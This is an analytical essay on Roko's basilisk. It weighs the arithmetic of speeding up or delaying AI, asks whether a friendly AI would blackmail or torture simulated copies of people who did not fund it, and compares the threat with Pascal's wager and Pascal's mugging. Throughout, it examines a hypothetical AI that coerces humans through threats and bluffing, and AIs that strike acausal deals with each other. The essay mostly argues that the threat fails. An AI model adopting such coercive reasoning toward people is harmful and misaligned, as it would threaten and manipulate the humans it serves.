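In Roko's scenario, the AI regretted delay because about 150,000 people died every day. The United Nations now estimates that about 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day. Others at the time shared this impatience. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the investor Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute, asked the audience about a list of possible dangers. According to The New Atlantis, about 30% raised their hands for the singularity taking too long, to laughter and applause, and Thiel said that this was perhaps the most dangerous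 of all.

By Bostrom's arithmetic, 170,000 deaths are negligible compared with even the smallest change in the risk of extinction. But he reached a different answer for people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today could live to see the new technology, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person, a disaster on the scale of world poverty. But he thought any reasonable estimate of the chance that some of them will live to see it would be at least about 1%. Those who did might live for an extremely long time, and everyone who died earlier would miss that chance. Someone who holds this view therefore has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

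We can make that comparison roughly by assuming that a friendly AI would end death from ageing and disease, and that a bad AI would kill everyone. About 0.76% of the world's population dies each year, so that share of people would lose their chance of rescue if the AI were delayed by a year. They would have been rescued only if the AI had turned out well, so the expected loss is 0.76% multiplied by the chance that it does. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a bad AI by more than this.

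| Chance that the AI kills everyone | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.72 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.38 percentage points |
| 95% | 0.04 percentage points |

Bostrom's total utilitarian, who also counts everyone who could ever live, would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk by about one in a billion. The two views therefore conflict only when delay makes AI a little safer. If ten years of research would cut the risk from 5% to 2%, the gain is 0.3 percentage points a year, and people who count only the living should hurry. If it would cut the risk from 50% to 40%, the gain is one percentage point a year, and both views favour waiting.

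In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom returned to the interests of people alive today. He compared building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He found that, under many of the assumptions he tried, these people should accept a substantial risk of catastrophe. The best course was often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warned that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

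Yudkowsky once raised money to build a friendly AI, but he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, now call for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everybody. If they are right, building one sooner would save almost none of the people who are dying now. Their opponents can reject their estimate of the risk, or accept that the risk is high and doubt that waiting would lower it. A pause in which nobody learns how to make AI safer loses 170,000 lives a day for no benefit, unless it prevents the AI from being built at all.

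Whether one engineer does more good than harm by speeding up an advanced AI depends on how much haste raises the risk of extinction. Suppose that 10,000 people are building the AI over ten years and that each brings it forward by a ten-thousandth of that time, or about nine hours. Around 62,000 people die in nine hours. If the AI has a 50% chance of turning out well, one engineer's work saves 31,000 of them in expectation. But if each year of haste adds a percentage point to the risk of extinction, bringing the AI forward by nine hours also causes 82,000 deaths in expectation, and the engineer does more harm than good. If a year of haste adds only a tenth of a point, the expected deaths fall to about 8,200 and the work is worth doing.

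A safety researcher whose work doesn't make AI arrive sooner avoids this problem, and so does a donor who funds such research. But the AI in Roko's scenario wants to arrive sooner. People who tried to satisfy it by funding faster development could make it less likely that any friendly AI would exist.

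## Whether a friendly AI would carry out the punishment

A threat gives a donor a reason to pay only if somebody might carry it out. In the sum, that chance is r, the probability that an AI punishes a given refuser if it comes to exist. Roko did not number his premises, but his argument that a friendly AI might punish refusers needs these five:

1. The sooner a friendly AI exists, the more people it saves, and if nobody builds it, it saves no one.
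2. People who expect punishment for holding back will give more, and their gifts will make the AI arrive sooner or make it more likely to arrive at all.
3. People who live before the AI can predict whether it would punish them, so its policy affects what they give.
4. The AI does whatever produces the most welfare in total, even if that is unjust to some people.
5. The AI can make refusers suffer, including those who died before anyone built it.

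Hardly anyone disputes that an AI able to end disease would save more people if it were built sooner, as long as rushing did not make it unfriendly. But the rest of the argument is much easier to doubt.

### Whether fear would bring the AI sooner

Fear of punishment could also delay the AI. Someone who believes that a project will produce a torturer can oppose it or, like Roko, press for a different design.

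The threat also reaches few people, since it applies only to those who have heard of it and take it seriously. *Roko's basilisk* reports a 2016 survey of 1,606 LessWrong readers on whether the idea had ever made them anxious. About 79% said no, 12% said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 9% said yes. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not be accurate even for that site, and anxious readers may not have donated anything. Still, the Singularity Institute was so small in 2010 that a few frightened donors could have noticeably increased its budget. Nobody knows whether they would have outweighed the people the threat turned against the project.

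### Punishment after the fact

The punishment would come too late to change what anyone had given, and would only use up resources. In a 2014 discussion on Reddit, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the threat.

Human punishment also often comes too late to undo the crime, but jailing one thief may discourage others. The AI would have nobody left to discourage, because it would already have been built. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a blog post that sets out the argument and rejects it, adds that once the AI was in charge, it would hardly matter whether people did good, since the AI would take care of everything.

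Roko answered that the AI might have precommitted. The philosopher Gregory Kavka showed in 1983 why this is difficult. In his toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a poison tomorrow afternoon. The poison would make you ill for a day. You receive the money in the morning and may then change your mind. You already know that you will have no reason to drink the poison by the afternoon, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. An AI is in a similar position if it benefits from people expecting punishment but has no reason to punish them afterwards.

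The AI also cannot commit itself to the punishment before it exists. Its designers could write the punishment into its program, but by the time they finished, the donors would already have paid for the work, so the designers would have no more reason to punish than the AI would. If they announced the punishment while they were still raising money, they would be making an ordinary threat of their own.

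Logical decision theories suggest a way around this, because an agent that follows one may act as if it had bound itself earlier. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) illustrates why a designer might want such an agent. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, He gives you $1 million, provided He has predicted that you would pay Him $5 if it landed heads. It lands heads, and He asks for the $5. Paying now gets you nothing, and most people would refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of half of $1 million minus half of $5, or $499,997.50. Someone programming an AI to play this game would therefore want it to pay.

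An AI that already exists is like the player who has seen the coin land heads. It gains nothing by punishing anyone now, but being the kind of AI that punishes may have made it more likely to exist. The two cases are alike only if the donors knew in advance what the AI would do, as well as God knows what the player would do.

### What Alice would have to know

Alice, who lives now, has read the program of Bob, who will run after her death and may punish her if she leaves him no money. Suppose her money would do 100 units of good from Bob's point of view, after subtracting what it costs her. Punishing her would use resources worth 1 unit to Bob and do Alice 1,000 units of harm. She leaves him the money if she expects him to punish a refusal, and otherwise keeps it.

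If she reads Bob's program perfectly, he gets 100 if he would punish her, without ever having to do it, and nothing if he would not. Bob therefore does better by being a program that would punish her, even though a Bob who followed causal decision theory would always prefer to save the 1 unit by not punishing her.

Now suppose that Alice can make mistakes. Let x be the chance that she expects punishment when Bob really would punish her, and y the chance that she expects it when he would not. Let s be what the punishment costs by Bob's own values. Being a punisher is then worth the following to Bob, compared with being harmless:

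(x − y)·100 − (1 − x)·s

The first part is the extra money Bob gets because Alice can tell what he is. The second is the cost of punishing her when she failed to predict it. The value of s is 1 if Bob cares only about his own resources, and 1,001 if he cares about Alice as much as about himself.

| What Alice can tell about Bob | x | y | Value of punishing if Bob ignores her suffering | Value of punishing if Bob counts her suffering |
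|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| She is right nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 79.9 | −20.1 |
| She is right 51 times in 100 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.51 | −488.49 |
| Nothing, and she guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −500.5 |
| Nothing, and she is usually afraid | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −100.1 |

In the last row, Alice pays nine times out of ten, and Bob still has no reason to punish her, because she would have paid just as often if he were harmless. Someone who has read Roko's post is probably in Alice's position. Their fear comes from an argument on a blog, and they would feel it whether or not any future AI was going to punish them.

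Yudkowsky relied on this point in his angry 2010 reply. He wrote that a superintelligence could have a motive to follow through only if people thought about it "in sufficient detail", and he was not sure he knew enough to do so himself. In 2014 he added that even someone trying to be blackmailed in this way would not know enough. *Roko's basilisk* compares a human modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human.

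The ant comparison may go too far. A beginner can predict that a chess champion will win without predicting any of the champion's moves, and Alice has to predict only one thing about Bob. If Bob ignores her suffering, he could gain by punishing her even if she were right only 51 times in 100. But a friendly AI would count her suffering, and in this example it would lose by punishing her even if she were right 90 times in 100.

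Theorists who study blackmail between AIs assume far more knowledge than any donor has. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a problem called retro blackmail, in which a researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original source code. The researcher predicts what an agent running that code would do, then decides whether to blackmail the AI. The problem also assumes that the researcher is honest, so the AI knows the threat is real. Donors have neither a copy of the future AI's code nor any assurance that the AI would be honest.

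Roko also had to assume that the AI would reason in a way that carries out such threats. Philosophers disagree about the right way to reason even in Newcomb's problem, where you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000, and a near-perfect predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expects you to leave the open one. *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems*, published in 2024 by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, describes tests of language models on such problems. The models differed considerably, but the more capable ones leaned towards evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about what others have done and therefore takes only the closed box. These results reveal very little about a future superintelligence, because language models learn from human writing, which includes arguments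 about these puzzles, and because a system that takes only the closed box might still never torture anyone.

### The incentive to bluff

Even if people's expectations did influence the AI's chances of existing, the AI would prefer that they expect punishment but that it never have to punish anyone. Yudkowsky made this objection in 2014 by comparing the threat to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. A blackmailing AI would defect by not torturing anyone.

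In the example, Bob gets 100 units from Alice if she fears him, whether or not he would really punish her. If she doesn't pay, only a Bob who really punishes has to spend resources. Bob therefore has a reason to be a real punisher only if Alice could tell if he were bluffing. She can't test him during her lifetime, because the punishment comes after her last chance to pay. A human blackmailer who never carries out a threat may lose credibility with the next victim, but the donors who funded the AI will never find out that it was bluffing.

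Yudkowsky thought that two AIs might overcome this problem if they knew each other very well and both badly wanted to cooperate. Each would try to prove to the other that it could be trusted. The victim of a threat has the opposite motive, because if Alice worked hard to make sure that Bob's threat was real, she would give him a reason to carry it out.

He said he knew of other obstacles but would not describe them, in case somebody found a way around the ones he had already explained. Readers cannot judge the obstacles he withheld, but the arguments about bluffing and Alice's knowledge do not depend on them.

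### Whether an AI that tortures could be friendly

Yudkowsky denied that an AI which tortured or blackmailed people could be called friendly. A commenter on *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* likewise wrote that if a project produced an AI willing to torture people to manipulate them, the project had failed to make a friendly one.

The point that an AI that tortures people is not "friendly" bears on what people would build, because designers who foresaw this behaviour in one design could choose another, as Yudkowsky said he would. Changing the label alone would not make the AI less dangerous.

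The designers might not foresee that their AI would punish people who did not help, particularly if it adopted this policy only after improving itself many times. But then donors probably would not have foreseen it either, and the policy could not have raised any money. If donors can tell that a design would punish them, the designers can too, and they can usually change it. The threat is most plausible if the designers knowingly build such an AI, which means they are no longer trying to build a friendly one. They might do this because they fear that a rival will build the same thing and punish them for stopping.

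Yudkowsky suggested in 2010 that a friendly AI would probably cancel out whatever a blackmailer had gained from its victims. If other AIs expected this, they would have less reason to blackmail anyone.

Roko could reply that people might be wrong about what their values imply. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would follow people's better-informed wishes, which might include things they now find repellent. Many people already approve of punishing those who leave a shared burden to others. But torturing someone for keeping part of their income is far more extreme, and Roko did not show that better-informed people would want it. He assumed that the AI would maximize everyone's total welfare, but coherent extrapolated volition does not require this.

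### The arithmetic for a strict maximiser

Suppose the designers did build an AI that cared only about total welfare and would accept the injustice, as Roko feared it might. He had some reason to expect people on LessWrong to take this seriously because, according to *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky had argued that one should torture a person for 50 years if this kept specks of dust out of the eyes of enough other people. The article objects that few readers of Ursula K. Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a story about a happy city that depends on the torture of one child, consider that city ideal.

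A strict maximiser would not care about that objection, but it would have to include the refusers' suffering in its total. In the earlier example, a person would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of the punishment. The same person would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, using the usual American figure of $10 million for a statistical life. One punishment therefore counts for as much as 100 deaths. It takes about 58 seconds for 100 people to die at Roko's figure of 150,000 deaths a day.

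Suppose that for every person who gives in, nine refuse and the AI punishes them. The nine punishments count as 900 deaths, which is how many people die in a little under nine minutes. The threat adds to total welfare only if the person who gives in speeds up the AI's arrival by more than that.

It is hard to say whether one donor could have sped up the arrival of a friendly AI enough to justify the threat. In 2010, a gift of $40,000 would have paid for about five weeks of the Singularity Institute's work. If that work were all that humanity needed for a friendly AI, the gift would bring the AI about five weeks sooner, and the threat would do far more good than harm. If the institute were doing only a ten-thousandth of the necessary work, the gift would bring the AI about five minutes sooner, and the threat would do more harm than good.

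Longer punishments are harder to justify. *The AI Does Not Hate You*, by the journalist Tom Chivers, describes a version in which the AI tortures a copy of the refuser's mind "for billions of subjective years" (quoted in the blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*). If the torture lasts one billion years, each year is only as bad as losing a year of ordinary life, and an early death costs someone 40 years, then punishing a single refuser is as bad as 25 million deaths, the number that occur worldwide in five and a half months. Even if each person the AI saved would have lived another thousand years, the punishment is as bad as all the deaths in a week. An AI that cared about total welfare would therefore use the mildest punishment that frightened people enough, and would prefer to bluff.

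The answer changes if the AI also counts everyone who might ever live. With 10³⁰ possible future lives, raising the chance of a good future by 1 in 10 billion is worth 10²⁰ lives, which far outweighs the suffering of everyone who refused to help. An AI that accepted this figure could not reject the threat merely because it was cruel. It would still have no reason to punish people whose donations did not depend on whether it would actually carry out the threat. But with so many lives at stake, even a tiny dependence might be enough to justify punishment, so the conclusion would depend on a probability that nobody can estimate.

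### Punishing the dead through copies

To punish people who died before it existed, the AI would have to make simulated copies of them, which it could do only if enough information about them survived. *Roko's basilisk* argues that most of this information would be gone and the AI could not recover it without reversing entropy, the tendency of physical systems to become disordered. Some LessWrong users were worried enough to look for ways to erase the evidence they had left behind. An AI could probably use a person's emails and photographs to make someone who resembled them, but these records leave out most of what the person remembered and felt.

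Threatening to punish a copy of you, even a perfect one, works only if you care what happens to it. Chivers explains the reasoning behind the threat: a perfect copy of your mind would essentially be you, so making one would amount to bringing you back to life. This treats a person as a pattern of information that could run on a computer as well as in a brain. Yudkowsky held that you should regard such a copy as yourself rather than as a twin who immediately starts to grow apart from you.

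*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* takes almost the opposite view and doubts that even your future self is the same person as you. Others think that a person lasts only as long as one living body or brain, so a copy made after your death is somebody else who has your memories. A weaker objection is that the copy stops being a copy as soon as the punishment begins, because the original never went through it. It is weaker because everyone will have new experiences tomorrow, and most people still care what happens to them then.

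*Roko's basilisk* claims that the threat becomes meaningless to people who do not identify with their copies. This is true only of people who are also indifferent to others. If the copy is a separate person who can suffer, the AI has in effect taken a hostage. To someone who values a stranger's dollar at 1/80 of their own, the copy's loss of $1 billion would matter as much as losing $12.5 million themselves. They have a reason to prevent it, but no stronger a reason than if the AI had threatened any other stranger. One commenter on the blog post pointed out that the AI would do better to threaten the victim's family and friends.

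In the earlier example, the threat changed the decision only for people who cared very little about strangers. If those people also think a copy of them would be someone else, they have almost no reason to fear punishment after they die. The threat could still influence someone who is very selfish and convinced that a copy made centuries later would be them.

Another version of the threat avoids the question of whether a copy is the same person. To predict what people would do, the AI might simulate them in the middle of their ordinary lives, and a person in a simulation could not tell that they were in one. If there is one simulation for each real person, you have about an even chance of already being in a simulation, where the AI could punish you directly. Stuart Armstrong had introduced this version on LessWrong in February 2010, but Roko did not use it. It still requires an AI with a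 reason to punish people for refusing to help. The AI would also have to consider that a more powerful AI might be simulating it, perhaps to find out whether it would torture anyone.

A commenter called Owlmirror found a conflict between the AI's motive for punishing people and its method, which is to torture copies of them. Roko's AI regrets the people who died before it could save them. If it can make copies accurate enough to count as the dead refusers, it can also recreate everyone else who died. It has then lost nobody by arriving late, and has no reason to punish those who delayed it. If its copies are not accurate enough, the dead are lost, but the AI cannot punish the dead refusers either, because it can only torture strangers who resemble them.

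The dilemma has a few ways out. The AI might be able to copy people who wrote a great deal online but not people who left no records, so it could punish people in the first group and still mourn those in the second. It might also regret the hunger and war that people suffered before it arrived, since bringing them back would not undo that suffering. Existential risk is a more serious exception, because if a catastrophe prevented people from building the AI, it could not bring anyone back. Owlmirror also considered that the AI might be able to copy only people who were still alive or whose brains had been preserved, in which case refusers who died without preservation would have nothing to fear.

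### Blame for a distant result

The science fiction writer Charles Stross raised a different objection in February 2013. If a friendly AI grew out of a seed AI, a simpler program that repeatedly improves itself, people alive today would have only a very indirect influence on whether the friendly AI came to exist. According to *Roko's basilisk*, Stross compared holding them responsible to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for not foreseeing what her descendant would do.

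Most people think blame depends on what someone could have known and controlled. Donors in 2010 did not know which research would lead to a friendly AI, or whether their money would help. An AI that shared this view would find little to blame them for, and nothing that deserved torture.

But Roko's AI would punish people to influence what they do, not because they deserve it, and a threat can influence innocent people too. Stross's objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an AI with humane values would carry out the punishment, but a strict maximiser could ignore blame. It would still have to consider how uncertain the effects of a donation were. If donors cannot tell which projects will lead to the AI, frightening them may send money to the wrong ones, and some of those may delay it.

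## Very small probabilities and AIs that would punish the opposite

The objections to Roko's threat make the punishment unlikely but do not rule it out. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of it could accept every objection and still feel uneasy about keeping their money. Philosophers have argued since the 17th century about how much a very unlikely outcome should influence a decision, beginning with arguments about God.

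### Pascal's wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is in people's interest even if they doubt He exists. The online post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives the possible outcomes roughly as follows.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **You believe** | Eternal bliss | Some tedious hours in church |
| **You do not believe** | Eternal punishment | Free Sunday mornings |

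If p is the chance that God exists, believing is worth p times an infinite reward, which is infinite for any p above zero. A believer gives up only a finite amount, so it makes no difference whether p is 50% or one in a trillion.

The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes the basilisk as a variation on this wager, and Singler's *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* considers how it draws on older religious arguments. In the running example, though, the punishment costs its victim $1 billion, so a donor who cares only about themselves should give $10,000 only if the gift lowers their chance of punishment by more than 1 in 100,000. Pascal's argument has no such cut-off because its stakes are infinite. Some people who retell Roko's story make the torture eternal, which would make the loss infinite too. But an AI would need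 energy to run the simulation, and as far as physicists know, it could reach only a finite amount.

Roko's donors would also pay far more than Pascal's believers, because they would have to give up all their disposable income. Someone with $40,000 a year to spare would give up $1.2 million over 30 years. For a selfish person, that would be worth it only if it lowered the chance of punishment by more than about 1 in 830.

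Pascal offered his readers infinite happiness, and in his own text he relied on this much more than on hell. Roko's AI offered contributors only the good future that it would also give to people who had never heard of it. Pascal also hoped that his readers would become believers, whereas Roko hoped that his would stop the AI. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* therefore objects to RationalWiki's description of the basilisk as "a futurist version of Pascal's wager".

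### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky showed in 2007 that a similar problem arises without infinite rewards. In his example, a stranger demands $5 and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. The number is so large that it has more digits than there are atoms in the universe. The chance that he is telling the truth is tiny, but unless it is almost unimaginably small, the expected loss is worth more than $5.

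Bostrom turned this into a dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger promises more. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is now 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

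The mugger succeeds because he can easily name a bigger number. Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less credible, but this protects him only if the probability he assigns to a promise being kept falls at least as fast as the promise grows.

Unlike Yudkowsky's mugger, Roko's AI sends no messages and cannot raise its offer. It would also punish each refuser personally, while the mugger threatens a crowd of strangers. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* adds that the AI would come from the same planet as its victims, perhaps within a few decades, which makes it much easier to believe in than a wizard from outside the universe. This is a fair reason to consider a future superintelligence more probable, but it does not make it likely that the AI would torture people who had not helped fund it.

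People who retell the story can still raise the stakes as the mugger does. By the earlier estimate, a billion years of torture is as bad as 25 million deaths, or $250 trillion at the usual American value of a life. If the loss is that large instead of $1 billion, a selfish person should pay $10,000 to remove a 1 in 25 billion chance of punishment. The storyteller has made the threat 250,000 times worse without offering any new evidence for it. The longer torture is also less likely, since an AI that cared about total welfare would prefer a milder punishment.

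### An AI that punishes contributors

In the 18th century, Denis Diderot replied to Pascal that an imam could argue the same way. If several gods each punish the followers of the others, people can't use the wager to decide which one to worship. The AI version of this objection is easier to work out because the losses are finite. Comparing infinite losses would mean subtracting infinity from infinity, which has no definite answer.

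Let q be the chance that an AI punishes refusers and spares contributors, and q′ the chance that an AI punishes contributors and spares refusers. Suppose that both would do the same harm, L, and ignore the tiny effect of one gift on which AI comes to exist. A refuser's expected loss is q·L and a contributor's is q′·L, so for a selfish donor the gift is worth

(q − q′)·L − c

An AI that would punish everybody adds the same amount to both losses, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. Suppose q is 2 in 100,000, which is high enough to make a selfish person give $10,000 if q′ is zero.

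| q′ | Worth of the protection | Net value of giving $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.5 in 100,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 2 in 100,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| 3 in 100,000 | −$10,000 | −$20,000 |

Here, the opposite threat only has to be half as likely as the original one to remove the reason for contributing. If the AI that punishes contributors would do ten times as much harm, it only has to be a twentieth as likely.

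The two probabilities don't need to cancel exactly for the objection to work, because a gap smaller than 1 in 100,000 is worth less than the gift. People who defend the threat often say, correctly, that exact cancellation is unlikely, but if both probabilities are very small, the gap between them must be small too. The objection is weaker if q is large. At Roko's figure of 1 in 500, q′ would have to be at least 199 in 100,000, or 99.5% of q, before a selfish donor could keep the money.

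### Which threat is more likely

The obvious reason to think that q is larger than q′ is that a friendly AI is more likely to exist, since people are trying to build one and nobody is trying to build an AI that tortures its own supporters. But q also depends on whether the friendly AI would punish anyone, which is very unlikely if it has humane values. People who try to build a friendly AI and fail might accidentally produce a hostile one, which would have no scruples about punishing people.

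Suppose there is a 50% chance of a friendly AI, which has a one-in-a-million chance of punishing refusers, and a 10% chance of a hostile AI, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of punishing those who funded its friendly rival. Then q is 5 in 10 million and q′ is 10 in 10 million. Contributors are in more danger than refusers, so the threat lowers the expected value of giving by $500. If the hostile AI is a hundred times less likely to punish contributors, the threat raises the expected value of giving by $490. Nobody can say which set of guesses is better, but both amounts are far below the $10,000 cost of the gift.

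A rival AI could have the same motive to punish as Roko's AI. If people may build a different AI instead of the friendly one, a gift that makes the friendly AI more likely makes its rival less likely. The rival would then gain by frightening people out of giving. This symmetry would not hold if the alternative to the friendly AI were extinction, because there would be no rival to punish anyone.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* attributes a similar objection to a LessWrong user called Interstice, who thought that so many possible AIs would be competing for influence that nobody could make an informed decision to obey one of them. The post replies that AIs able to make acausal threats should also be able to make acausal agreements with each other, and would gain more by cooperating. Even if so, someone who expects such an agreement still has to guess its terms, which could be to punish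 refusers or to leave humans alone.

A reader of *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* imagined AIs competing for donors by offering better terms. "Roko's Judge" threatens refusers as the basilisk does, but also rewards supporters, so donors prefer it. "Roko's Discounter" offers the same terms for as little as one cent. "Roko's Benefactor" drops the punishment and wins because most people would rather not see others suffer. Another reader replied that the winner could be an AI that promised everything and kept none of its promises. Donors cannot tell these AIs apart, and they have no more evidence for the basilisk than for the Benefactor.

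An AI might punish contributors even if it had no rival to defeat. Roth (2022), in *Roko's Wager*, first suggests that God might reward people who withheld belief for lack of evidence and punish those who believed without it. He then tells a story in which engineers who fear the basilisk build it. The AI helps humanity but finds its existence unbearably boring. It will not destroy itself because too many people have come to depend on it, so it takes revenge on its makers. The AI's motive is about as easy to imagine as the one in Roko's story, though Roth's AI is fictional and an AI with humane values would be no more likely to kill its makers than to torture people who refused to help.

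At least one person has reported fearing that unfriendly AIs would punish her for trying to help, the opposite of Roko's fear that a friendly AI might punish people who helped too little. In 2025 The New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to expect all unfriendly AIs to band together and torture her for as long as the universe lasted if she kept trying to save the world.

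Her fear is not evidence that unfriendly AIs would do this, just as other readers' nightmares are not evidence for Roko's version. But it shows that taking such threats seriously can give a person a reason to stop helping. Someone who thinks the two threats are equally likely and equally harmful should ignore both when deciding whether to give.

### Whether to ignore tiny probabilities

A simpler answer to the mugger would be to treat any chance below some level as zero. Philosophers disagree about whether this is reasonable. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain the difficulty in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), which begins with a story. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. This looks like a good trade. The devil then offers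 100 years, with the chance again 0.1% lower, and so on. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night.

Each trade seemed an improvement, but the result seems terrible. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. The first is recklessness, which means giving up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormously better. The second is timidity, which means that at some point no gain, however large, is worth a tiny extra risk. The third is rejecting the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

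Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless conclusion in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One of his examples is a choice between spending $2,000 on malaria nets, which would save one life, and spending it on research into whether minds could run on an exotic form of matter in the very distant future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a tiny chance of making an enormous number of happy lives possible. Wilkinson thinks the research is better if that number is large enough. He argues that anyone who denies this has to let their choice depend on absurdly small differences in probability, or give opposite answers to two choices with the same structure. They may even have to change their mind because of events in distant places that they cannot affect.

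Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that it is reasonable to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. He imagines a stranger who hands you a baby and asks you to torture it, claiming that this will prevent the suffering of many creatures in a distant galaxy. If you multiply the probability that the claim is true by the number of creatures, the stranger only has to name a large enough number to make torture the better choice. Monton puts his own limit at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a limit of 1 in 10,000 because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which such a man does not worry about.

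Wilkinson's arguments are hard to answer if one wants a single consistent rule for every possible choice. But they do not imply that anyone must help build Roko's AI. Someone who bases decisions on tiny probabilities must also count the tiny chance that an AI would punish those who helped, and work out whether it is larger than the chance that an AI would punish those who did not.

### Whether giving to reduce existential risk survives

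In the running example, one gift raises the chance of a good future by only 1 in 10 billion. A rule of ignoring small probabilities might therefore remove both the threat and the ordinary reason for giving. The table shows the effect of three limits if the gift also lowered the donor's risk of punishment by 2 in 100,000.

| Ignore chances below | Effect on humanity's future | Protection from punishment |
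|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | Ignored | Ignored |
| 1 in a million | Ignored | Counted |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | Counted | Counted |

With these numbers, no limit both removes the threat and keeps the benefit to humanity. A limit would do both only if the chance of punishment were below 1 in 10 billion, and then the protection would be worth less than ten cents anyway.

The answer also depends on how one describes the gift. A million gifts of this size would together raise the chance of a good future by 1 in 10,000, which even Buffon would count. The EA Forum's reference entry *Pascal's mugging* makes the same criticism of any fixed limit, that describing a risk differently can move it across the limit. A believer in the basilisk could do the same by adding up the chances for a thousand different designs of punishing AI. The problem hardly arises for a government, because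 Jones's calculation of what a country should spend concerns a risk of around 1%, and national spending might remove a noticeable part of it.

The entry also describes a penalty for claims to have great influence. It starts from the assumption that the chance of being able to affect 10ⁿ people is about 1 in 10ⁿ. A mugger who threatens a thousand times as many people is then a thousand times less credible, and gains nothing. For friendly AI, the penalty gives a donor a 1 in 10 billion chance of deciding the fate of 10 billion people, which is close to the example, or a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of deciding the fate of Bostrom's 10³⁰ people. Either way, the $10,000 gift saves about one life in expectation, which is in the same range as spending the money on mosquito nets.

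Yudkowsky has pointed out that this penalty, taken strictly, would make people refuse to believe they could affect vast numbers of others even when they had excellent evidence for it. It also doesn't counter Roko's threat, which is frightening because of how much one person would suffer. That would require a similar penalty for extreme suffering.

Holden Karnofsky proposed looking at the quality of the evidence instead, in a 2011 post on the GiveWell blog. Suppose that most charities achieve somewhere between −1 and 1 units of good per dollar, and that a rough calculation credits one of them with x units but could easily be wrong by x. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best estimate after combining them is

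x / (1 + x²)

A calculated value of 1 becomes 0.5, a value of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a value of 1,000 becomes 0.001. Past a certain point, a donor should expect less good from a gift as its claimed value rises, unless better evidence comes with the claim.

This greatly lowers both Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar and the value of protection from the AI. Donors can improve their estimate of what research achieves by looking at its results or asking other experts to check it, but they have no comparable way to learn whether a future AI will punish refusers. People already act on very small chances when they have evidence for them. Americans have roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of dying on a ten-mile car journey, and most still wear a seat belt. Karnofsky's approach gives donors a reason to ignore the basilisk while still funding research they have examined and found promising.

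### A letter asking for $3,000

After Dinner Conversation's *E64. "The Machine"*, a philosophy podcast episode, discusses a short story by Harman Burgess written as a letter to a friend. According to After Dinner Conversation's summary, the letter writer is working on a program that will spread to other computers and merge with them until it becomes a conscious superintelligence. He expects it to master time travel and go back to punish anyone who failed to help. He asks his friend for $3,000 and makes clear that the AI might punish the friend for refusing.

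If avoiding the punishment is worth $1 billion, a selfish friend should pay if the money lowers the chance of punishment by more than 3 in a million. One of the podcast's three hosts said he would send the money, and the other two were less interested. They guessed that more than a few people would pay if somebody sent a thousand such letters asking for $100 each. For $100, a reduction of 1 in 10 million is enough to justify paying.

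The letter is poor evidence that the machine will ever exist, because a swindler would write the same thing. Suppose one such writer in a million is really building the machine he describes, and the machine has a one-in-a-million chance of punishing the friend. Removing the risk is then worth a tenth of a cent. But the writer could describe a worse punishment, and a bad enough one could justify any price.

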